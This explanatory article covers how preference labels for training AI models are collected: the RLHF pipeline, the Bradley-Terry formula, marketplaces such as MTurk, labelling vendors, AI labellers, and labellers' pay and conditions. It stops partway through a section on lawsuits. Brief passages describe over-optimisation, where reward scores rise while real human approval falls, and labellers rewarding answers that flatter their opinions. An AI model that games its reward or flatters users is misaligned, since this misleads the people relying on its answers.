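# Crowdsourced preference labels for training AI models

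## What preference labels are and how crowds came to supply them

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement that one output of an AI model is better than another for the same prompt. Developers of language and image models collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels and train on them, so that the models produce more of the kind of output people pick. Most of the people who give the labels are paid. Some found the work on open marketplaces, websites where anyone who qualifies can do small tasks for small sums. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Others work for labelling vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit and manage workers and sell the labels to AI developers. Researchers call these people annotators, raters, crowdworkers or contractors, and "labeller" covers them all.

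The basic task is a comparison, in which a labeller sees one prompt with two outputs and picks the better one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert gives a pair that could be used this way. In February 2025, Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT with GPT-4o to "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One poem is in neat rhymed couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other rhymes loosely and draws its optimism from a joke that a fish with a three-second memory finds every lap of the bowl new.

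Suppose a labeller reads both poems, prefers the couplets and clicks on them. No fact about goldfish or poetry makes this choice right or wrong. The click adds one row to a dataset, containing the prompt, the two poems and the labeller's choice. The row does not record why the labeller chose the couplets, or whether they read to the end.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had its labellers hold whole conversations. The labeller typed a message, saw two replies and chose one, and the chat continued from that reply. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Labellers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers discarded the choices marked with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, however strong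 they were.

### From clicks to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such rows to change a model's behaviour. It has three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train against the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI started with a GPT-3 model it had already trained on example answers written by labellers.

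Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which was a quick way to collect comparisons. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. This step used about 33,000 prompts.

They then fitted the reward model, a language model altered to take in a prompt and an answer and put out a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it until the answers that labellers preferred tend to get higher numbers than those they ranked lower. The reward model is useful because it can score answers that no labeller has seen, so a few tens of thousands of rankings can stand in for human judgements on any number of new outputs.

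In the last step, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to favour higher-scoring answers. People added no labels at this stage. OpenAI's team included a penalty for straying far from the starting model, to guard against over-optimisation, in which scores keep rising while people's real approval falls. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's answers, as Anthropic did roughly every week for about five weeks.

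Training on preference labels worked well enough that companies wanted more of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### The formula that links scores to choices

Fitting a reward model takes some rule that connects scores to clicks. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

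$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% probability that A is preferred. If 60% of people prefer A, the gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73% and a gap of 2 to 88%.

The developer knows which responses the labellers chose and uses the formula to infer the scores. The reward model's current scores imply a probability for each choice a labeller made, and the training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores A 2 points above B, the penalty is about 0.13 when the labeller picked A and about 2.13 when the labeller picked B. In the second case, training moves the two scores towards each other. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at values that make the recorded choices, taken together, as probable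 as the model can make them.

Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. OpenAI's team set the zero point so that labellers' own written answers averaged zero. Elo ratings in chess work the same way on a different scale. Bai and colleagues give a conversion of about 174 Elo points to one point of reward, so an answer preferred 60% of the time leads the other by roughly 70 Elo points.

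The formula gives every answer a single score, so it cannot represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert objects that preferences can be circular in this way, that they change over time and with the framing of a question, and that helpfulness, honesty, tone and length are all combined into one score. These are fair criticisms of the formula as a theory of what people want, but it predicts labellers' choices better than they might suggest. Bai and colleagues checked reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons and found that the predicted probabilities matched labellers' choices very closely, at least on the kind of answers the models had trained on. The fit was slightly worse with harmlessness comparisons mixed in.

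### Why developers ask for comparisons

Training requires a numerical score to maximize, and for some tasks a program can compute it. A program can check whether a maths answer matches the solution, and a few lines of code can check whether a description of the ocean is all in lowercase. But nobody can write a formula for "a good answer", "a kinder tone" or "a clearer explanation", and much of what people ask of a chatbot involves qualities like these. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its biggest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize".

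A developer could elicit those intuitions by paying people to write example answers, and OpenAI did some of that too. But judging answers is easier than writing them. According to *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, one of the core reasons the method works is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they could not have written the good one themselves. Someone who can't write good poems can still choose between two poems about goldfish. Judging is also easier than writing for AI models, which is partly why some developers now have them do some of the judging.

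Labellers can also rate each answer alone, say from 1 to 5. Developers collect these ratings mostly as supplementary information, and commonly train on comparisons instead. One labeller's 4 may be another's 3, and asking them to choose between two answers avoids this inconsistency.

A comparison shows only that one answer is better than the other, and both may be wrong. Judging an answer is easier than writing one when the labeller only has to read it, but the advantage shrinks when the labeller also has to check it. Anthropic told its labellers that lying isn't helpful, yet they still often preferred replies containing broken web links, a falsehood they could have caught with one click.

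### From tagging photographs to stating preferences

Online crowd work existed before it was used to collect preference labels. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk (MTurk) in 2005, having first built it to help label data on its own store, according to a 2007 New York Times report cited in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton that hid a human chess master, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Customers, known as requesters, posted small jobs called Human Intelligence Tasks, which workers around the world did, often for a few cents each. Amazon's *FAQs* gave as examples identifying objects in a photo or video, removing duplicate data and transcribing audio.

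Krista Pawloski, a worker who later became an organiser, started on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2008 by tagging photographs with as many keywords as possible. A picture of a cloud might get "sky", "daylight" and "atmosphere", Pawloski recalls in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an article for the magazine In These Times. Another job was to say "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times. Researchers also used the site for text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, built datasets there to help models learn common sense. In 2018 Amazon tried to present the marketplace as a data annotation tool for AI training, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

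Most of these tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a cloud, have a right answer or close to one. In RLHF, workers instead say which of two outputs they prefer. Researchers first developed the method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, then applied it to text summaries from 2019. By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to train general-purpose assistants. MTurk workers, who had spent years labeling photographs, supplied about 80% of the data in Anthropic's 2022 project by choosing between pairs of replies.

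### Majority vote and pooling

With that change, the word "averaging" came to cover two quite different procedures, and much confusion about crowd labels comes from mixing them up.

Majority vote means giving the same item to several labellers and keeping the most common answer. It suits the photograph, because if two people out of three see a cloud, the third probably made a mistake. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built repeated labelling into its tools. According to its *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, a customer who enters 3 in the field for workers per item gets three people's labels on each item, which the software then combines. AWS advises that more workers can improve the labels on complex jobs but may make no difference on simple ones.

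Pooling means fitting one reward model to labels from many people, using training data that doesn't identify who gave each label. Each comparison needs only one judge. Any averaging happens inside the reward model, across similar comparisons. In Anthropic's project, the person holding the conversation made each choice alone, and the researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

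If 100 labellers judge the same pair of goldfish poems and 60 choose the couplets, a majority vote records only that the couplets won. A reward model fitted to all 100 labels also takes account of the 40 dissenters, whose labels hold the gap down to 0.41. If each labeller instead judges a different pair, one poem in couplets and one not, and 60 again choose couplets, there can be no majority vote because each pair has only one judge. A pooled reward model can still learn that couplets are worth about 0.41, provided the pairs are otherwise alike. But it cannot learn from these labels whether all 100 people lean slightly towards couplets or whether 60 love them and 40 can't stand them, because both crowds produce the same score.

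Most preference datasets rely on pooling. This makes economic sense, since the money spent on having a second person judge an old comparison could have paid for a new one. Nobody outside the companies can say very precisely how large that majority is because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### The vendors and the end of MTurk

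As the questions changed, AI companies turned to different suppliers. OpenAI hired its InstructGPT labellers through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, and AI companies now tend to use specialist vendors for judgements that need vetted or expert workers. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000, with labels arriving in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks and much of the early batches being discarded. Some preference data now comes from ordinary users instead. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures per prompt and learns from the one the user selects. AI models also supply some of the judgements, though the proportions of human and AI labels used for the latest models are not public.

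MTurk declined during this period. Amazon closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. In late August, Amazon announced in a banner on the site that MTurk would "permanently close" on 30 September, giving no reason beyond "an assessment". Krystal Kauffman, a former MTurk worker, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner at first, and that most of the workers she came across heard the news from one another. Amazon sent a bulk email two days after the first headlines.

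Amazon shut MTurk "for good" on 30 September, as scheduled, Pawloski reported in In These Times on 16 October. Amazon had been quietly divesting for years while competitors such as Outlier, Appen, Mercor and Prolific gained market share. Its documentation had put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but that was never a recent count, and the company has not disclosed how many were still active at the end. Even so, The Next Web describes a market for labelled data that has grown, with newer firms selling curated workforces, whereas MTurk sold access to whoever was logged in.

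## Choosing who labels

A developer who wants 50,000 comparisons can pay workers on an open marketplace, buy from a labelling vendor or train a small team of contractors. It can also hire specialists, ask the people who already use its product, or have another AI model judge. These sources differ widely in price, speed and what the judges know. Almost anyone can choose between two short poems, but telling which of two tax memos would get a client fined takes knowledge of tax law.

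### An open marketplace

Anthropic hired workers for its 2022 assistant on both Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which closed in September 2026. Bai and colleagues report that the MTurk workers produced data much faster. These workers supplied most of the roughly 160,000 comparisons. On Upwork, Anthropic could easily pay people by the hour, which made it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations, because workers paid a fixed fee per task earn less per hour when they take time to think.

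Anthropic invited only workers in the United States who held the Masters qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record on the site. The researchers had also tried the general and international pools and thought the quality was considerably lower, but they based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study.

They then identified the most prolific workers, about 20 people who together accounted for about 80% of the data, and vetted only those. The researchers read the workers' conversations for sophistication and variety instead of checking their labels, on the conjecture that people who wrote well and drew the AI into interesting discussions would also be good judges of its replies. Reading a few chats was simpler than grading hundreds of choices. It also made sense to assess the workers' writing because they wrote the prompts, and dull prompts would have made the data less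 useful however well the workers judged the replies. Those who passed joined a list of "select" workers and a Slack channel where they could report problems.

This is an indirect test of judgement, and when the researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Still, individual workers can be unreliable if the "wisdom of the crowd" holds, meaning that their mistakes cancel out when a reward model pools their labels. On the same sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model, which was trained on workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers had. This hints that some mistakes did cancel out, though both the sample and the difference are small.

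An open marketplace suits short tasks that need ordinary literacy and plenty of variety. The fee per task understates the cost, since the developer also has to build the interface, find good workers and answer their messages.

### A team the developer trains

OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them to label data for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers who would notice harmful or upsetting content, so they had candidates from Upwork and Scale AI flag sensitive passages and rank model answers, then measured how often the candidates' labels matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers marked these replies out of 7. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7.

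Finally, OpenAI asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. It wanted a team that could collectively cover many groups, but it could not legally hire on demographic criteria. The researchers used their judgement to select the final team of about 40 contractors.

Hiring labelers who agree with the researchers makes the labels more consistent, but it also builds the researchers' tastes into the data before anyone has read the instructions. Anthropic mostly avoided this by not looking at the labels, but its data was noisier as a result. I don't think either team had a neutral option.

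OpenAI kept its team of labelers small so that researchers could talk easily with people doing the job full-time. It trained the labelers, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. This took up researchers' time, but OpenAI saved money elsewhere by having only one person label most comparisons.

Close contact with labellers matters more when the task is long. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier OpenAI project that taught GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. To compare two answers, a labeller read each one with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and could mark which claims they supported before choosing between the answers. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. Most of the contractors had a university degree. OpenAI gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours,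 checked their work by hand and paid them by the hour. It recruited first through Upwork and then through Surge AI to get more people, ending with 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI.

Labellers trained on a long instruction document no longer judge like ordinary readers. Nakano and colleagues worried about this when comparing WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, so they hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions and gave them a much shorter guide.

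### How few people can make a crowd

WebGPT's top five contractors provided about half of its data. The project collected about 21,500 comparisons and 6,200 demonstrations, in which a person spent about 15 minutes answering a question using the browser. Together, these took roughly 5,100 hours. If the five contractors did half of that work, they averaged over 500 hours each, or about three months full-time.

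A headcount of 56 therefore overstates the variety of opinion in the data. A better measure starts from the chance that two labels drawn at random came from the same person. If $s_i$ is the share of the data that person $i$ provided, the equivalent number of equal contributors is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

With five people giving 10% each and the other 51 splitting the rest evenly, $N$ is about 18. Any less even split within the two groups would lower $N$. For Anthropic's MTurk workers at the time of vetting, when 20 people gave 80% of the data, $N$ is at most about 31, however many others took part.

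Pooling labels cancels a quirk only if the quirk affects a small part of the data. If one of WebGPT's five busiest contractors preferred long answers, about a tenth of the labels would lean that way, and the reward model would learn some of that preference.

To check whether a small team's labels reflect other people's preferences, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. New labellers who had not taken the screening test also preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original team. So the reward models had learned much more than the individual tastes of 40 people. But the new labellers came from the same vendors, so the result covers only the kind of person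 those vendors hire.

### Buying from a vendor

A research team that needs a million comparisons can't recruit labellers by reading chats. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, the open-weight model it released in 2023, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had used the year before. The labellers wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model and chose one.

The data arrived in weekly batches, and Lambert counts 14 stages of collection. Meta could not order everything at the start because each round of training changed how Llama 2 wrote, and a reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those it trained on. Practitioners call comparisons "on-policy" when the outputs come from the model in training or a closely related model. Developers need these comparisons, so they can't stockpile labels, and a vendor who delivers late holds up the training.

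Meta also found that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the finished model, at least for the example answers it had people write. Its researchers compared 180 of these answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. They concluded that they could spend more of the labelling effort on preference comparisons.

Lambert writes that a contract with a good vendor can be hard to get, because these vendors have more demand than staff and favour large budgets and famous names. A newcomer may have to wait, while a well-known laboratory gets a discount on its first batches. The standard terms often forbid the buyer to openly release what it makes with the data. This restriction is easy to miss and matters a great deal to academic and open-source teams.

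Buyer and vendor then agree on dates and on instructions that spell out priorities and awkward cases. Buyers have to book labellers for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. A buyer whose next model will be a month late can't always move the booking, because the vendor has already planned those labellers' time.

The first weeks of a typical six-week contract are for calibration. The buyer reads the incoming data, finds what labellers have misunderstood, and corrects the instructions. It discards more of these early batches than of later ones, even though it has paid for them. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see the data improve the model. This requires a working system for training and testing from the first day, because without one the buyer cannot tell the vendor what to change. Lambert describes first-time buyers who reach the last weeks still paying for comparisons of outputs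 from a model they have no confidence in. He estimates that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

Lambert says some vendors have delivered what they agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and calls this a recurring pattern. Others have advertised companies as customers without having worked with them. Lambert knows the trade but gives no names or numbers, so this warning can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur.

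A vendor makes the most sense for a developer that needs many labels on a schedule and can act on each batch as it arrives. The developer doesn't have to find and manage hundreds of labelers, but it won't know most of them.

### A product's own users

A company with a popular chatbot can show its users two answers and ask which they prefer. The company pays no wages for these labels, and the users know what they meant by their questions, while hired labellers often have to guess. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors, who mostly judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, could have misread what a customer wanted.

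But users come to get something done, and judging answers interrupts them. Lambert gives an example from an early version of ChatGPT in which the two answers were so similar in content that choosing either would have meant little. Users can also react to things other than the answer. Some think a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, is less intelligent if it replies very quickly. Many products ask only for a thumbs up or down on a single answer. This is not a preference label because it does not compare answers, but researchers have developed training methods that can use it.

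Labellers may also reward flattery, because a person who has put an opinion into a question may prefer the answer that agrees with it. Lambert, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, asks whether one person should write the prompt and another should judge the answers. Anthropic's and Meta's labellers did both jobs. Separating the jobs removes the temptation to reward agreement, but the judge then has to work out what the writer wanted. It also makes long conversations impractical, because the writer has to wait for the judge's choice before typing the next message.

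Users can judge well whether a picture matches what they had in mind or an email sounds like them, but they are much less able to judge a response to a question they asked because they didn't know the answer.

### Specialists and written criteria

OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT labellers to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge. A developer who wants a model to do legal or medical work can't skip those items, which is one reason vendors now recruit lawyers and doctors.

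*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. It reports that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was the exception because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. Nobody had an equivalent test for financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars for professionals to write such tests.

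The result is usually a rubric, a detailed list of what a good answer must contain. A rubric for a letter to a landlord might give points for the correct notice period and deduct points for citing a lease clause that doesn't exist. Some workers write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics, use them to mark chatbots' answers, or write the ideal answer, known as a golden output. Sometimes the client wants rubrics only for problems that its model still gets wrong, so the worker first has to find such a problem, called a stumper.

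In the largest projects Dzieza describes, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers act out the work of a company. They produce a hundred or more documents, such as the meeting notes and forecasts of an invented mining firm considering a move into data centres. Another team then uses the documents to devise tasks that a model working in the simulated office will fail.

Unlike a preference label, a rubric records the reasons for a judgement, and another person or an AI model can apply them to any number of answers. This reuse is the argument for paying a specialist to spend several hours on one task, when a WebGPT comparison took ten minutes. The drawback is that one lawyer's idea of a good letter may become the standard for thousands of answers, with no other labellers' opinions to average it against. Rubrics ought to work best where a profession largely agrees on what good work is, but vendors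 are trying them more widely. Dzieza found an advertisement for an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers, who would have to explain the jokes logically.

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment service that matched technology companies with engineers abroad, and switched to training data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor pays around two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be about $400 million for those six months.

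In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Investors are also backing competitors such as Snorkel AI, as Deutscher (2026) reported in September in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*.

Vendors' claims about their workforces need care because they don't show a buyer who will label its data. Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but in March Dzieza had reported the company's figure of about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. If both figures are right, fewer than one in a hundred of those experts work in a given week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records.

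Relying on one large vendor also carries risk. After a security breach at Mercor in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company and had not resumed it by July. Dina (2026) writes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost a client because of the breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also customers, so rival laboratories depended on the same supplier's security.

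### AI models as labellers

Vendors sell human expertise, so they forbid their workers to use AI, but some use it anyway. One retail specialist told Dzieza that the time allowed for each task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to write requests that they would fail. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human, so her client was paying specialist rates for work that chatbots had partly done.

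Many developers openly use AI judgements. An AI labeller reads two answers, along with any criteria the developer supplies, and picks one. It doesn't have to be booked and can judge a model's new outputs the day they appear, which removes the timing problem that causes tension in vendor contracts. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF use no human data and rely on AI feedback or someone else's reward model instead. The largest recent human preference datasets released for training come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

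Some pairs can be labelled without a judge. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish, once with the condition that every sentence start with the letter g and once without it, and records the poem that followed the condition as the better one. In mathematics, a correct solution can likewise be recorded as better than an incorrect one. Mercor is preparing for more work to be done without judges. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds copies of workplace software where AI agents can practise tasks. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback for part of the work.

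AI labellers suit large volumes of fairly routine judgements, especially where the criteria are explicit. However, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so asking it many times usually corrects fewer of them than asking many people, whose different habits cancel out to some extent.

Combining human and language model labelling can provide volume without giving up human judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs this way. People carefully verified a smaller set of labels, and language models used those as guidance for sorting the rest. The researchers trained eight reward models on the 26 million pairs they kept, and these models outperformed earlier ones on seven standard tests. Further experiments showed that both the number of pairs and the care taken in selecting and checking them contributed to the gains. With this method people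 label a much smaller share of the data, but a mistake in one of their labels can spread to the many pairs that a model sorts using that label as guidance.

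## Setting pay and working conditions

An AI company that buys preference labels often leaves the hiring to someone else, and the labeller may never learn which company the work is for. Dzieza describes Katya (a pseudonym), who lost her content marketing work to AI and then saw a LinkedIn advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. The link led to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her. Mercor then offered her a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

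Katya liked the work and thought it paid well. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor's next offer left her 45 minutes between signing the contract and joining a training call on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

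This arrangement lets developers put hundreds of people on a project and end it within days, which is useful when each round of training changes what needs labelling. The labellers carry the risk, because they have no notice period and no pay between projects.

### Freelancers, employees and the firms in between

People who label through open marketplaces and vendors' platforms usually work as freelancers. Under California law, employees are entitled to the minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses, but independent contractors are not, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. A vendor that uses freelancers therefore has a cheaper and more flexible workforce, as long as no court decides that they are employees.

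Other labellers are employed by outsourcing firms that sell their time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes how such firms manage much of the human work behind AI and face accusations of underpayment and wage theft. The pattern exists in rich countries too. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Most of their work came through layers of contractors, and only 23% of those surveyed had health insurance through an employer.

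Responsibility for the terms is disputed. Margarida Silva holds the large technology companies responsible in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), written for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinationals. Silva calls the work essential but "largely precarious and invisible". Companies further down the supply chain also place responsibility on those above them. In September 2025, while San Francisco's labour office was investigating Scale AI, an Upwork spokesperson said that classifying workers correctly was "ultimately the responsibility of the hiring business" (Business News Orange County, 2025).

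Vendors and requesters pay by the task or by the hour. On MTurk, requesters set a fee per task, with a minimum of one cent, and a worker got nothing if the requester rejected the answer. An hourly wage can become a fee per task if the vendor also limits the paid time for each task. Steve McKinney, a former Scale worker, sued the company over this in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used algorithms to reduce or refuse pay when they exceeded a project's time limit. Suppose a labeller earns $30 an hour on tasks with a 30-minute limit. If a careful reading takes 45 minutes and the vendor pays for only 30, the labeller earns $20 an hour, while one who skims and finishes on time still earns $30.

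### What an advertised rate leaves out

Labellers also spend time on things that nobody pays for. They search for tasks, wait for new ones to appear, read instructions and take qualifying tests. A fair measure of their pay has to count those hours:

$$\text{real hourly pay} = \frac{\text{advertised rate} \times \text{hours on tasks} \times (1 - \text{share rejected})}{\text{hours on tasks} + \text{hours searching or waiting} + \text{hours of unpaid training}}$$

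If a labeller gets $1 per comparison and needs four minutes for each, the advertised rate is $15 an hour. In a week when she does 435 comparisons, she works 29 hours and expects $435. The hourly rate and weekly hours match the medians that AWU-CWA and TechEquity found.

She also spends eight hours at her computer waiting for tasks, which lowers her pay to $11.76 an hour. That is a long wait but not an unusual one, since 26% of the surveyed workers waited more than eight hours a week. Only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Two hours of unpaid training lower her pay to $11.15 an hour. The buyer then rejects 22 of her comparisons, or about 5%, which leaves her with $413 for 39 hours. That is $10.59 an hour, 29% below the advertised rate.

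Most of the worker's lost pay comes from waiting for tasks. If the buyer released them steadily enough that she never had to wait, her real pay would rise by about a quarter, to $13.32, at the same fee. Buyers who want to improve pay on a fixed budget could start with this change.

A worker whose task is rejected loses the fee and can also find it harder to get future work. Many MTurk requesters admitted only workers with a high approval rate, the share of their past tasks that requesters had accepted. A newcomer with 100 finished tasks falls below a 99% threshold after two rejections, whereas someone with 10,000 can have 100 rejected and still meet it. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), workers reported that requesters often rejected work automatically or without explanation. One requester's mistake could therefore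 prevent a careful worker from getting tasks from other requesters.

### What labellers earn

Reported pay ranges from under $2 to $400 an hour. In the best-known measurement of pay on MTurk, Hara and colleagues logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. Huang and colleagues note that, by Hara and colleagues' estimate, 95% of workers earned less than the minimum wage where they lived. At the high end, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* describes a radiologist who made about as much in one hour on a data project as another contractor made in a week.

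| Workers | Date | Pay per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk workers | published 2018 | median $1.77, mean $3.13 | measured by Hara and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues |
| Sama's staff in Kenya, labelling harmful text | 2021–22 | about $1.32 to $2 | take-home pay, reported by TIME |
| Labellers for Safe RLHF, a research project in Beijing | 2023 | $7.02 to $9.09 | the researchers' own estimate |
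| US data workers | 2025 | median $15 | workers' answers, for paid hours only; AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Workers on Scale's Outlier platform | 2024 | $25 to $40 | promised rate, alleged in a lawsuit; Virginia Lawyers Weekly |
| Copywriters hired through Mercor | reported 2026 | $45 and up | advertised rate; Dzieza |
| US civil rights attorneys | October 2026 | up to $400 | advertised maximum; EconoTimes |

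These numbers are not directly comparable, because the low ones are mostly what people took home or what researchers measured, and the high ones are mostly what vendors offered. An attorney who is paid $400 an hour but gets only three hours of work a month earns less from labelling than a full-time worker paid $15 an hour. AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiply the median wage in their survey by the median of 29 paid hours a week to get $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers they surveyed relied on public assistance, mainly for food and health care.

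Whether a rate is fair also depends on what else the worker could earn locally and how many of their working hours it covers. Safe RLHF notes that its rates were well above Beijing's hourly minimum wage of $3.55. They were roughly two to two and a half times that minimum, but the lowest of them would have been below or only slightly above the US federal minimum of $7.25.

### Why people take the work

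Many labellers value the job, including some who complain about it. Huang and colleagues found that 70.4% of their respondents said they earned more on MTurk than they would elsewhere, and another 22.4% said they earned the same. These answers are hard to reconcile with a median of $1.77 an hour. One reason may be that the survey included only US workers with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more. It would have missed people who had tried MTurk and quit because they disliked it. Respondents also reported their own earnings, with no logs to check them against.

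Some workers have few other jobs open to them. Kauffman turned to MTurk in 2015 after an illness made working from home necessary, when remote jobs were much rarer. Single parents, carers and people with disabilities came for similar reasons. Kauffman says that MTurk did offer flexibility, but rejects the idea that workers simply chose low pay, because many had no real alternative. A badly paid job can still be the best one available to somebody, and removing it without replacing it leaves that person worse off.

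*Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) reports that specialist labellers include professionals who have been laid off or fear it, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra money, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find a job. A project that disappears after two days is a nuisance to someone with a salary, but it led Katya, another labeller, to postpone getting a home. Because the same contract can suit one labeller and harm another, a buyer can't learn much from a vendor's average satisfaction score about the people who depend on the income.

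### Sama's workers in Kenya

The most famous dispute about the labour behind ChatGPT concerned workers who sorted harmful text into categories, rather than comparing answers as preference labellers do. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and self-harm. OpenAI needed the labels to train a tool that detects such material.

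Perrigo found that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift and that the content had scarred them. Sama said that it expected 70 passages per shift, that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. Sama ended the work in February 2022, months before the contracts were due to end. In July 2023, several workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate.

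A gap like the one between the $12.50 and the take-home pay can also arise with preference labels. A buyer who pays a vendor generously can't be sure the labeller gets the money unless the contract sets the labeller's wage as well as the vendor's price. Preference labelling can also involve harmful content, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests requires people to write or judge them. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an AFP report (Rojas), gives the example of a system that learns to write autopsy reports from thousands of crime-scene images that people have sorted.

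### The suits over employment status

In his case against Scale, McKinney made claims about pay and also alleged that the company took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. He considered this the kind of control an employer exercises.

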